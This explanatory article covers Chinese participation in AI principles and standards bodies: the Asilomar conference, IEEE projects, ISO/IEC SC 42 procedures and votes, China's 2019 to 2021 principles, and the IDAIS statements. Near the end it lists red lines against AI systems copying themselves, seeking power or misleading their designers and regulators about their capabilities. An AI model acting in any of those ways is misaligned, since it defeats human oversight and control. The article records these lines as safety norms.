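# Chinese participation in international AI principles and standards: the Asilomar AI Principles, the IEEE and ISO/IEC

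## What are these bodies, and what does taking part in them involve?

Since 2017 Chinese scientists, companies and state bodies have taken part in several international efforts to write down how developers should make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, held in California in January 2017. The IEEE, a US-based professional society of engineers, runs a programme on AI ethics and writes technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42.

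Participation works differently in each. A Chinese researcher can sign the Asilomar AI Principles without anyone's approval. A Chinese company can become a voting member of some IEEE projects. In SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, China has one vote, which a state agency casts.

### Principles and standards

Principles are short statements of what AI developers ought to do. A group writes them, often at a meeting or in an open letter, and anyone who agrees may endorse them. Nobody enforces them. Under one of the Asilomar principles, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operating life, but the principle does not specify how safe they should be, how to test them, or who should run the test.

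A standard is a document setting out terms, methods or requirements that a recognised body has agreed under its own procedure. It is usually longer than a set of principles, and an engineer can check a product or a company against it.

The IEEE's ethics programme, the Global Initiative, shows how standards can grow out of principles. It began in April 2016 and first produced a long discussion text, *Ethically Aligned Design*. It also encouraged its members to propose standards projects based on their work, and an IEEE background paper lists eleven, numbered P7000 to P7010. While a principle on fail-safe design would only require that systems fail safely, the P7009 project set out to write procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system does so, on a scale from weak to strong.

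Principles and standards both start out voluntary, but standards come closer to having force because a law or contract can require compliance with them. International standards also have a special status under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in the Directives, the rulebook for their technical work.

### Who sits in an ISO/IEC committee

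The members of ISO and IEC are countries, each represented by a single national body that casts its vote. In ISO, China's national body is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a state agency, and the United States' is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit. ISO and IEC share a joint technical committee on information technology, JTC 1, and SC 42 is one of its subcommittees. The Directives give each country one vote in all of these joint committees.

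A national body can join each committee as a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member). P-members must vote and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A national body with neither role may still vote on the two late drafts of an international standard, so the total number of votes can exceed the number of P-members.

Working groups under the committee write the standards. The participating members appoint experts to these groups, and some experts come from outside organisations with a formal link to the committee. An expert appointed by a national body acts in a personal capacity and does not officially represent the country. Working groups decide by consensus, without national votes.

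Several people have posts in this system:

- The chair runs the committee, has no vote, and judges whether it has reached consensus. SC 42's chair is Wael Diab of the United States, whose term runs to the end of 2027 according to ISO. ANSI provides the secretariat.
- A convenor chairs a working group. The committee appoints convenors for up to three years at a time, after an open call for candidates, and may reappoint them without limit.
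- A project leader manages the development of one document and stays with it until publication.
- A project editor holds the pen on that document and works accepted comments into the draft, following the group's instructions. Where the committee appoints no editor, the project leader does the job.

The Directives require all of them to set aside their national position while in post. Such a rule is hard to enforce. A convenor arranges the meetings and an editor proposes the wording that others react to, so both have some discretion. How much of it they use in a country's favour has to be judged case by case, on the evidence.

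ISO (2026) told its members in May that a single edition of the Directives would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 rules from 5 October 2026. It described the project editor as a new, optional role, but SC 42 has had project editors since at least October 2020, when it reappointed them for eleven projects (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

### From proposal to published standard

A standard passes through up to seven stages. The periods below are those of the 2026 Directives.

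| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | Members study an idea, which lapses after 24 months without a formal proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, over 8 to 16 weeks |
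| Enquiry | Draft international standard | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies may vote, over 6 weeks |
| Publication | International standard | ISO and IEC publish the text |

Two thirds of the participating members voting must approve a new project. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those in favour must also promise to provide experts for the work. A country therefore cannot start a project alone, even if nobody opposes it. The proposing country does have an early advantage, because it nominates the project leader and, under the Directives, must make every effort to supply a first draft.

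Most of the bargaining over content happens at the committee stage. The Directives define consensus as general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Committee leaders must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but no country has a veto. If the leaders cannot resolve it, they may go ahead, and an objector can then appeal.

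By the final draft, the text is closed to technical changes, and members can only accept or reject it. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication without this stage. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a full standard can get one extension of up to a year.

Committees can also publish weaker documents. A technical specification suits a subject still under development. It may contain requirements, and it needs the approval of two thirds of the participating members voting. A technical report is only informative and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. It needs a simple majority of the participating members voting. SC 42 has produced both kinds as well as full international standards, and a count of the "ISO standards" a country has led can hide the difference.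 ISO/IEC TR 24372, for instance, is a technical report that gives an overview of computational approaches to AI, so it has no requirements to comply with.

### What one vote is worth

At the enquiry stage, at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour of a draft international standard, and no more than one quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The same rules apply to the final draft.

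If 30 participating members and eight other national bodies vote, there are 38 votes in all. Two thirds of 30 is 20, so the first test requires at least 20 approvals. One quarter of 38 is 9.5, so the draft fails if it receives ten or more negative votes.

If exactly 20 participating members approve the draft, the other ten have voted against it, which is too many for the second test. The draft therefore needs at least 21 approvals from participating members, and 21 is enough only if none of the eight other countries votes against it. If two of them do, no more than seven participating members can vote against the draft, so it needs 23 approvals.

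China's vote is one thirty-eighth of the total, the same as that of the United States or Luxembourg. To defeat a draft, China would need nine other countries to vote against it, each giving technical reasons. To get a draft approved, it would need the support of at least 20 other participating members. Abstentions make blocking easier. If ten of the 30 participating members abstain, 28 votes remain and eight negative votes are enough to block the draft.

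Numbers like these favour countries that coordinate. ISO/IEC JTC 1's summary of the parent committee's May 2026 plenary lists 25 participating members, including China, Russia and the United States. Ten belong to the European Union. They vote separately and need not agree, but if all ten opposed the draft in the example, it would fail. China has no comparable group of neighbours on the list, so its influence on a text depends much more on what its experts do in the working groups, and whom they persuade there, than on the final vote.

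### The IEEE, where countries have no vote

The IEEE's standards association, IEEE SA, has no national bodies. In an individual project, people take part in their own name and each voter has one vote, whoever employs them. In an entity-based project, the members are organisations, such as companies, universities and institutes. Each member sends a representative and has one vote, however many engineers it brings.

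A Chinese company can join an entity-based IEEE project without a nomination from SAC, whereas its engineers would normally need one to join an SC 42 working group. Chinese participation is also harder to measure in the IEEE, because China has no national vote there and a company's vote may reflect its commercial interest, government policy, both or neither.

The IEEE's ethics programme was open to individuals. More than 100 experts produced the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. By the second version, the IEEE counted more than 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. The text is closer to principles than to a standard, since it offers issues and candidate recommendations for discussion.

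The IEEE also has a formal link to SC 42 as a category A liaison under the Directives. It may comment on drafts, nominate experts and propose new work there, but it may not vote.

### The Chinese organisations

Five Chinese organisations come up repeatedly in this field.

SAC is in charge of standards in China and represents the country in ISO. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), under the industry ministry, does much of the daily work on AI standards. The mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, prepares China's positions for the international SC 42 and writes Chinese national standards on AI. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, also writes standards on AI safety and security. (ISO's own TC 260, which covers human resource management, is unrelated.) The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry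 ministry, studies AI policy, tests AI products and helps draft standards.

Mirror committees are an ordinary part of ISO and IEC work, since every national body has to collect views at home before it votes. China's committee is large. More than 70 experts attended its first meeting in person on 6 August 2020, and 300 joined online, according to Wu (2020), a report for SESEC, which European institutions fund to follow Chinese standards work. CESI provides the committee's secretariat. Its December 2025 meeting drew over 400 representatives of government agencies, industry and academia, according to SESEC (2026). Its July 2025 meeting drew more than 600, and SESEC noted that a second body, the National AI Standardization General Group, set up in 2018, held its plenary at the same event.

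Within the mirror committee, a group on basic standards manages work sent to and received from the international SC 42. SESEC lists CESI as the group's leader, with deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecoms company ZTE. A state institute, a university and a company therefore share the preparation of China's positions. Wu reported that the committee's first work plan included the aim of speeding up the conversion of national standards into international ones.

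### Four measures of participation

Reports on China's role in AI standards often conflate forms of participation that differ greatly in importance. From weakest to strongest, these can be ranked as attending, signing, holding a post and getting text adopted.

Attending means being present at a conference, in a working group or on a membership list. SC 42's plenary in Singapore in April 2026 drew more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries, including China and the United States (Indiplomacy, 2026). Attendance is weak evidence of any further involvement. A participating member that misses two committee meetings in a row and has no experts in the technical work risks demotion to observer, so some countries may attend mainly to keep their place. Attendance does let people hear objections early and get to know the drafters.

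Signing means publicly agreeing to a text, whoever wrote it. Researchers sign when they endorse a set of principles, and national bodies sign when they vote for a finished draft. A signature commits the signer's reputation but does not show that the signer changed the text. Collective approval reveals even less about any one country. The *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) state that they passed unanimously unless otherwise noted, so the record does not distinguish a delegation that fought for a resolution from one that merely let it through.

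Holding a post means serving as a chair, convenor, project leader, project editor or similar. Posts are easy to document. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1 names Ning Sun of China as convenor of SC 42's working group 5 in its 2024 list of officers, and the October 2020 reappointments include Wanzhong Ma of China as editor of the technical report TR 24372. A post takes time and skill, and it usually requires the confidence of other countries, since the committee makes the appointment. It does not prove influence, because the holder may only have entered other people's amendments.

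The strongest measure is getting text adopted, meaning that wording, a definition or a method that a participant proposed appears in the published document. Launching a project counts only if the proposer's material is still there at publication. The best evidence would be a comparison of the first and final drafts, along with the comments each country submitted. SC 42's secretariat compiles those comments for members, but ISO keeps the committee's working documents behind a login, and published standards do not identify who wrote each clause. Outsiders can therefore document the three weaker measures fairly well, but for the strongest they often have to infer influence from who proposed a project and who edited it.

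## How much part did Chinese researchers have in the Asilomar AI Principles?

Chinese institutions had almost no part in drafting the Asilomar AI Principles. Only one of the roughly 150 people at the conference that produced them worked for a Chinese organisation. The text reached Chinese readers afterwards, through a translation, teaching material at a Shanghai university and a book that a Chinese internet company and a state research institute published in November 2017.

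### How the conference wrote the principles

The Future of Life Institute held its invitation-only Beneficial AI conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

Before the conference, the organisers reviewed earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps so they could reduce it to a set of principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the new version. They added principles, reworded others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers asked all the attendees which versions they supported. Each of the 23 principles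 on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) puts attendance at 146. If everyone answered the last survey, a principle needed 132 supporters and could pass even if 14 people objected. Anyone could propose wording in a small group, but the people who chose the earlier reports and wrote the first list probably had the most say over the text.

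As far as the published names show, none of the organisers worked in China. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists the seven members of the scientific organising committee with their affiliations, which were MIT, Microsoft, Google, IBM and the University of Padua, Berkeley, and Cornell. The institute's account does not name the reports that the organisers reviewed. In an interview with Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, Lin, an American philosopher who attended and signed, described the result as "something like a meta-analysis" of existing proposals. His examples of earlier principles came from Stanford University, the IEEE and the White House, all in the United States.

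### What the principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives the full final text, which has three groups of principles. Five principles on research issues cover the aims, funding and culture of AI research. Thirteen on ethics and values cover topics including safety, responsibility, privacy, the sharing of benefits and autonomous weapons. The last five, on longer-term issues, concern AI much more capable than the systems of 2017.

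Five of the 23 matter most for cooperation between countries:

- Race avoidance (no. 5): teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety standards.
- Shared benefit (no. 14): AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible.
- Human control (no. 16): humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, and the systems should pursue objectives that humans have chosen.
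- Recursive self-improvement (no. 22): strict safety and control measures must apply to any AI system designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity.
- Common good (no. 23): developers should build superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses human abilities, only to serve ethical ideals that many people share, and to benefit humanity as a whole and not a single state or organisation.

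Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in its annual report that the principles "had real teeth". He was referring to their subject matter rather than enforcement, since they openly mention superintelligence, self-improving systems and risks to human existence, which an earlier open letter from the institute had left vague. The organisers called the principles "aspirational goals" in the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

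Lin supported the common good principle but thought it would be hard to apply. He told Conn that people would first have to find a common set of ethical values, and that if they couldn't, someone would have to judge whose ethics to follow. He had a similar worry about the word "beneficial", which means different things to different people. The conference had only one participant from a Chinese institution, so it was unlikely to reveal whether Chinese researchers understood these words in the same way.

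### Counting the Chinese participants

The standard figures on Chinese involvement come from Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The report counts people by where they worked, not by nationality. Of more than 150 attendees at Asilomar, only Andrew Ng, then at the internet company Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. None of the 37 researchers in the Future of Life Institute's AI safety grant programme did their research at one. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the institute's open letter on autonomous weapons, three were based at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

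The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* supports the first count. Of its 149 biographies, only Ng's gives a current Chinese employer, and he was an adjunct professor at Stanford as well as Baidu's chief scientist. A few others had earlier ties to China. Fuxin Li of Oregon State University, who also spoke at the grant holders' workshop before the conference, had earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Martina Kunz, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had spent time at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had worked for Baidu. The total varies slightly between sources, from 146 in the annual report to 157 in the caption and list of absentees that accompany the group photograph, but the difference doesn't affect Ding's point.

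Ng's documented part was limited to attending and speaking on a panel about how AI automates and augments work. The panels on policy, law and ethics had no speaker from a Chinese institution, although the policy panel included the director of a US intelligence research agency and a United Nations official. Ng may have influenced the wording of the principles in a small group, but the institute's account does not attribute any wording to individuals.

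Ding's own figures suggest that one in 150 was low for China, which had many AI researchers at the time. He put China's share of the world's AI experts at 13.1%, and its share of presentations at a leading AI conference in 2015 at 20.5%. At 13.1%, about 19 of the 146 places would have gone to people from China. This is only a rough comparison, because the organisers also invited economists, philosophers, lawyers and an actor. Japan was poorly represented too. The biographies include only one academic from a Japanese university, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo.

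The same calculation for the weapons letter gives around 450 expected signers, compared with three actual ones. This gap is better evidence of Chinese researchers' own choices than the attendance figure, because the letter, unlike the conference, was open, but it is still hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and a scientist at a state university might have been wary of taking a public position on a military question. Others may never have seen the letter. The institute's *AI Open Letter Chinese* (2017), the Chinese version of its other early letter, on research priorities, is dated 15 May 2017, about two years after the original.

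Ding concluded that China engaged little with Western institutions on AI safety, but he also presented evidence that Chinese experts were interested in the subject. His best evidence was a Chinese book about the Asilomar principles.

### The principles in Chinese

The institute's page for the principles links to Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian versions. An undated bilingual copy is also in a course folder on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computer science department. It gives each principle in English with a Chinese translation underneath, and does not name the translator.

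Most of the translation is faithful, but several principles changed meaning on the way.

| Principle | English | Chinese, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| 5, race avoidance (title) | Race avoidance | Avoid competition (避免竞争) |
| 6, safety | Safe and secure, and verifiably so where feasible | Safe and reliable, with applicability and feasibility open to verification |
| 11, human values | Dignity, rights, freedoms | Dignity, power (权力), freedoms |
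| 17, non-subversion | Social and civic processes | Social and civic order (秩序) |
| 19, capability caution | Avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on AI | Avoid assuming too high an upper limit on AI |
| 23, common good | Develop superintelligence only for shared ideals and all humanity | The development of superintelligence is for shared ideals and all humanity |

The change to principle 19 is the most serious, because it nearly reverses the meaning. The English is a caution against being sure that AI will stop at some level, while the Chinese is a caution against expecting too much of it. The Chinese version of principle 23 drops the word "only", which turns a restriction into a statement of purpose. The safety principle no longer requires developers to verify safety itself. It may use "reliable" because Chinese has one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security, so a literal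 translation of "safe and secure" would have repeated it.

The replacement of "rights" with "power" is more likely a typing slip than a political choice. The two Chinese words sound the same and differ in one character. The same swap occurs in principle 12, where it makes little political sense, and principle 13 has an unrelated misspelling. The choice of "order" in principle 17 is harder to explain as a slip, though it could be a loose translation. Students who read English could check the Chinese against the English in the line above. It is not known how many did, or how many courses used the text.

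### The Tencent and CAICT book

In November 2017, ten months after the conference, the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and the state research institute CAICT published a book on AI as a matter of national strategy. The book is a stronger sign of uptake, as one chapter discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. This account of the book relies on Ding's translation.

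Tencent and CAICT took the principles seriously, and in another chapter of the book they urged China to write its own guidelines on AI ethics and to move from "being a follower to being a leader" in legislation and other fields. Ding read this as linking leadership on ethics and safety to strategic advantage.

Not everyone connected with the book agreed with its call for regulation. CAICT launched it at a seminar with people from the Supreme People's Court, Tsinghua University and Tencent. Weixing Shen, dean of Tsinghua's law school, argued that society should embrace AI as an unstoppable trend and not worry about it excessively. Guobin Li, who headed a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to tackle the legal and policy problems before they arose. Ding also found that some Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation, while a wide range of researchers were helping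 to translate the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*.

### Later signatures and later meetings

Chinese researchers who missed the conference could still sign the principles. More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and the Future of Life Institute now lists 5,720 signers. The institute does not break that total down by country, and Ding's count of signers covers only the weapons letter. It is therefore unclear whether many Chinese researchers signed the principles after 2017.

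Two later meetings provide better evidence. In October 2017 the University of Tokyo, a Japanese company and two Cambridge research centres held a one-day event for the same community. The organisers acknowledged in the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* that most initiatives on beneficial AI were Western and mainly from English-speaking countries, and that other voices needed to join them. Two of the 19 panel speaker places in the programme went to people from China-based bodies: Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute China Center and Danit Gal of Peking University. Gal also sat on the organising committee, a role that nobody from a Chinese institution had at Asilomar. No Chinese company was on the corporate panel.

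The Future of Life Institute held its next conference, Beneficial AGI 2019, in Puerto Rico in January 2019. It focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, calls the classic goal of AI research. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Possible Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* records that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed possible paths to AGI on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom and Irina Higgins. One speaker is too few to establish that Chinese attendance had grown. But Zeng was more closely connected to Chinese policy than Ng had been at Baidu, because he worked at a state research academy in Beijing and, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, sat on a national committee on AI governance under China's science ministry.

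Zeng had links to Asilomar through the Berggruen Institute. The institute's chairman and president both attended Asilomar, its China centre sent a speaker to Tokyo, and Zeng was a fellow of that centre from 2018 to 2020. He was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (May 2019), which also encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. It is reasonable to suspect that Asilomar had some influence on him, but these contacts alone do not prove it.

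### A Western text, or a shared one?

Some would call the principles a Western text because of who attended the conference. Blue and Hogan (2024) provide much of the argument for this view in *Getting democracy wrong*, although they criticise expert and industry control, not the absence of China. They compare the 2017 conference with one at Asilomar in 1975, where scientists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. They argue that both times an invited group of experts decided which questions counted, and everybody else could only react. The paper wrongly puts attendance in 2017 at over 1,000, but the true number was lower, which makes the group more exclusive and strengthens their case.

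Applied to China, the argument is strong on procedure, because Chinese institutions had no part in choosing the sources or organising the meeting and had only one vote in the final survey. It is weaker on content. Nobody has shown that a larger Chinese group would have rejected any of the 23 principles, and several, such as shared benefit and the avoidance of a race, are not obviously tied to any one country's views. Disagreement is more likely over the principles on personal liberty, privacy and civic processes. Ten or fifteen more participants from China might have changed the wording of these principles or voted for them as they stood.

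The opposite view is that attendance in January 2017 mattered less than what Chinese readers later did with the text. Principles work by persuasion, so a detailed discussion in a book from Tencent and a ministry's research institute could reach more of the people who shape Chinese policy than a few more Chinese attendees in California would have. The evidence is promising but thin, since it rests mainly on one book and one set of teaching material. Chinese readers also took up the principles too late to change them. The Future of Life Institute invited further discussion and signatures, but it had already settled the 23 principles, and a Chinese researcher who wanted different wording would have to write a new document.

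## What principles have Chinese scientists written or signed since Asilomar?

Chinese institutions published four sets of AI principles between May 2019 and September 2021. They address many of the same topics as the Asilomar AI Principles but include little on catastrophic risk. Since October 2023, some of the same scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues that go further than Asilomar and list things no AI system should be able to do.

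### The Chinese texts of 2019 to 2021

Chinese institutions and companies had discussed AI ethics before 2019. A 2018 white paper from the standards institute CESI recommended considering human interest, liability, and the consistency of rights and responsibilities, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study of Chinese AI governance by the German institute MERICS. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, discussed his company's AI principles at a government conference on 26 May 2018, twelve days before Google published its own, according to a timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019).

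The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, and Yi Zeng led the drafting. The science ministry and the city government back BAAI, according to *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools. Tsinghua and Peking universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry alliance that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the text on the day of its release, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Of the fifteen principles, seven concern research and development, three use, and five governance. Under the principles, developers should keep making their systems more robust and controllable, users should know enough about a system to avoid misusing it, and applications that could have huge effects on employment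 should be treated with caution.

Six days later the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released a draft joint pledge on self-discipline. A group of institutions led by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, had launched the alliance in 2017. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge calls the alliance "pseudo-official" for that reason. The alliance had more than 250 regular members, and its 29 council vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Danit Gal, who helped to organise the 2017 Tokyo meeting, writes in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that CAICT drafted the pledge with the industry ministry's backing.

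Signers of the pledge would promise to keep AI systems safe and controllable throughout their life, so that humans could supervise them and promptly take over. They would also carry out ethical reviews, strengthen supervision within the industry, help write international standards, and find ways to measure qualities such as controllability and transparency. Gal considered the article on reviews and supervision unique among AI principles worldwide, because it went some way towards enforcement. But the draft sets no penalty for breaking the pledge, and New America thought it unclear whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version.

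On 17 June 2019, a national expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight Governance Principles, which MERICS calls the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University directed the committee, according to China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, and Zeng was a member. The English text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), covers harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety, responsibility, collaboration and "agile governance" (updating the rules as the technology develops). Some of its goals are loose. For example, developers should "gradually achieve" systems that others can audit and trace, but the committee set no date.

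The committee also called for an international consensus on AI governance, on condition that countries fully respect each other's principles and practices. The Asilomar principles have no such condition, but Chinese texts still include it. For example, China Daily reported on a 2026 AI research initiative that urges respect for differences in countries' histories, cultures, social systems and development paths.

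On 25 September 2021 the same committee published its Ethical Norms, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Under the basic requirements, people may refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time or shut the system down, and AI must always remain under human control. The introduction to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the Norms specify no enforcement or punishments.

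### The Chinese texts beside Asilomar

On five subjects that matter for international cooperation, the closest Chinese passages compare with Asilomar as follows.

| Subject | Asilomar | Nearest Chinese text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Teams cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety standards | Beijing AI Principles: cooperate globally and across sectors to avoid a "malicious AI race" | The Chinese text does not mention safety standards |
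| Human control | Humans choose whether and how to delegate decisions | Ethical Norms: humans may refuse, leave or shut down an AI system at any time | The Chinese text adds a right to stop the system |
| Long-term risk | Plan for catastrophic and existential risks, and strictly control self-improving AI | Beijing AI Principles: encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | The Chinese text has no existential risk and no limit on self-improvement |
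| Privacy | People control their data, and AI must not unreasonably curtail their liberty | Governance Principles: people have a right to know and to choose, and can withdraw permission | The Chinese text does not link personal data to liberty |
| Shared benefit | Benefit and empower as many people as possible | Beijing AI Principles: benefit as many people as possible, especially those easily neglected | The Chinese text also opposes data and platform monopolies |

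The Chinese documents and the Asilomar principles are closest on shared benefit. The Chinese wording on human control is more concrete, since an engineer can check whether a system has an off switch more easily than whether humans "chose" to delegate a decision. Asilomar is much stronger on long-term risk. The Governance Principles only call for research into future risks from more advanced AI, and the Ethical Norms tell people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks.

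The Asilomar principles and the three Chinese texts of 2019 also cover some different subjects. The 23 Asilomar principles, published by the Future of Life Institute, include one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, one on explaining AI decisions in court, and one on respecting the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. None of the Chinese texts has an equivalent to any of these. They do mention freedom, dignity and human rights, but the Governance Principles pair respect for human rights with safeguarding "societal security". The Chinese texts also cover monopolies, the environment and the training of users, which the Asilomar principles do not.

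The most distinctive Chinese idea is harmony between humans and machines. The Beijing AI Principles call for cooperation on AI to follow a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". According to Gal, Zeng explains that in Chinese philosophy living things evolve in harmony rather than in competition. The Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms also promote harmony between humans and machines. The industry pledge, however, begins with human-centredness and asks developers to prevent AI from weakening or replacing humanity's position. Zeng's part in both the Beijing text and the state committee may explain some of this pattern. None of the four texts bases a specific requirement on harmony, so the idea has little effect on what developers would have to do.

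The long-term outlook of the Beijing principles was unusual among AI principles, as Zeng knew from his own research. Gal also called it unique among global texts, but that goes too far, because Asilomar had included a group of principles on longer-term issues two years earlier.

### What systematic comparisons found

Before he drafted the Beijing text, Zeng co-wrote *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), which collected 27 proposals, including the Asilomar principles. Thirteen came from academic and non-profit groups, ten from companies and four from governments. A research centre of China's science ministry supported the work.

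The researchers chose ten topics, such as privacy, safety and accountability, and picked keywords for each. To catch words with similar meanings they used word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. For each keyword they ranked other words by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a measure of similarity, then discarded the first word with a plainly different meaning and everything ranked below it. They counted a proposal as covering a topic if it contained at least one of the remaining words. A proposal that mentioned eight of the ten topics therefore scored 80%, however briefly it discussed them.

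Only one proposal covered all ten topics, and most had nothing on AGI or superintelligence. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security. They wrote significantly less about accountability than academics did. Zeng and his co-authors concluded that no set of principles was complete, and that linking them would be better than adopting any one. They also recommended more planning for AGI and a move from human-centred design to a "harmonious" design that considers both humans and future AI. Both ideas reappeared in the Beijing principles five months later.

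The sample is a poor guide to differences between China and the West. Two of the four government texts came from the same Japanese ministry, and none was Chinese. The only Chinese proposal, the *Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles*, was on the website of Zeng's own institute and covered eight topics in little detail. Counting words also has limits. Zeng and colleagues noticed that "race" meant competition in Asilomar but ethnicity in a trade union's principles. Their method also treats safety and security as separate topics, so a Chinese text's score would depend on how the translator rendered *anquan*, which covers both.

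The number of proposals kept growing, and *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) counted at least 76 worldwide by the end of October 2020. The review *From What to How* compares the Beijing principles with texts from the European Commission, the OECD and two related academic frameworks, and finds a "remarkable similarity". But its comparison table uses the research and development part of the Beijing principles, whereas the clauses on symbiosis and superintelligence are in the governance part. The review also warns that agreement on principles does not yet change how anyone designs an algorithm.

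### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists began to write principles together in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, supports the series.

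The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, lists 19 signers. Four were from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng and BAAI's chairman, HongJiang Zhang. The signers wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, which none of the Chinese principles had said. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability and require independent audits, and AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. They also proposed immediately shutting down any system that crossed certain "red lines", but did not say what the lines should be.

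The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, filled this gap. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- Replication and improvement: AI systems should be unable to copy or upgrade themselves unless humans explicitly agree and take part.
- Power: no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
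- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The first line is much stricter than the Asilomar principle on self-improving AI, which allows such systems under strict control measures. The signers also proposed that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit finds that their domestic rules fall short of global standards. But the lines set no thresholds for "unduly", "substantially" or "serious", so two regulators could apply the same line differently.

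Thirteen of the 24 signers in Beijing were Chinese, including Xue Lan, the director of the committee behind the Governance Principles, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. People from Chinese AI companies signed for the first time, among them the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) reports that Toby Ord of Oxford University found "remarkable agreement" on safety at the meeting, although Ord was himself a signer.

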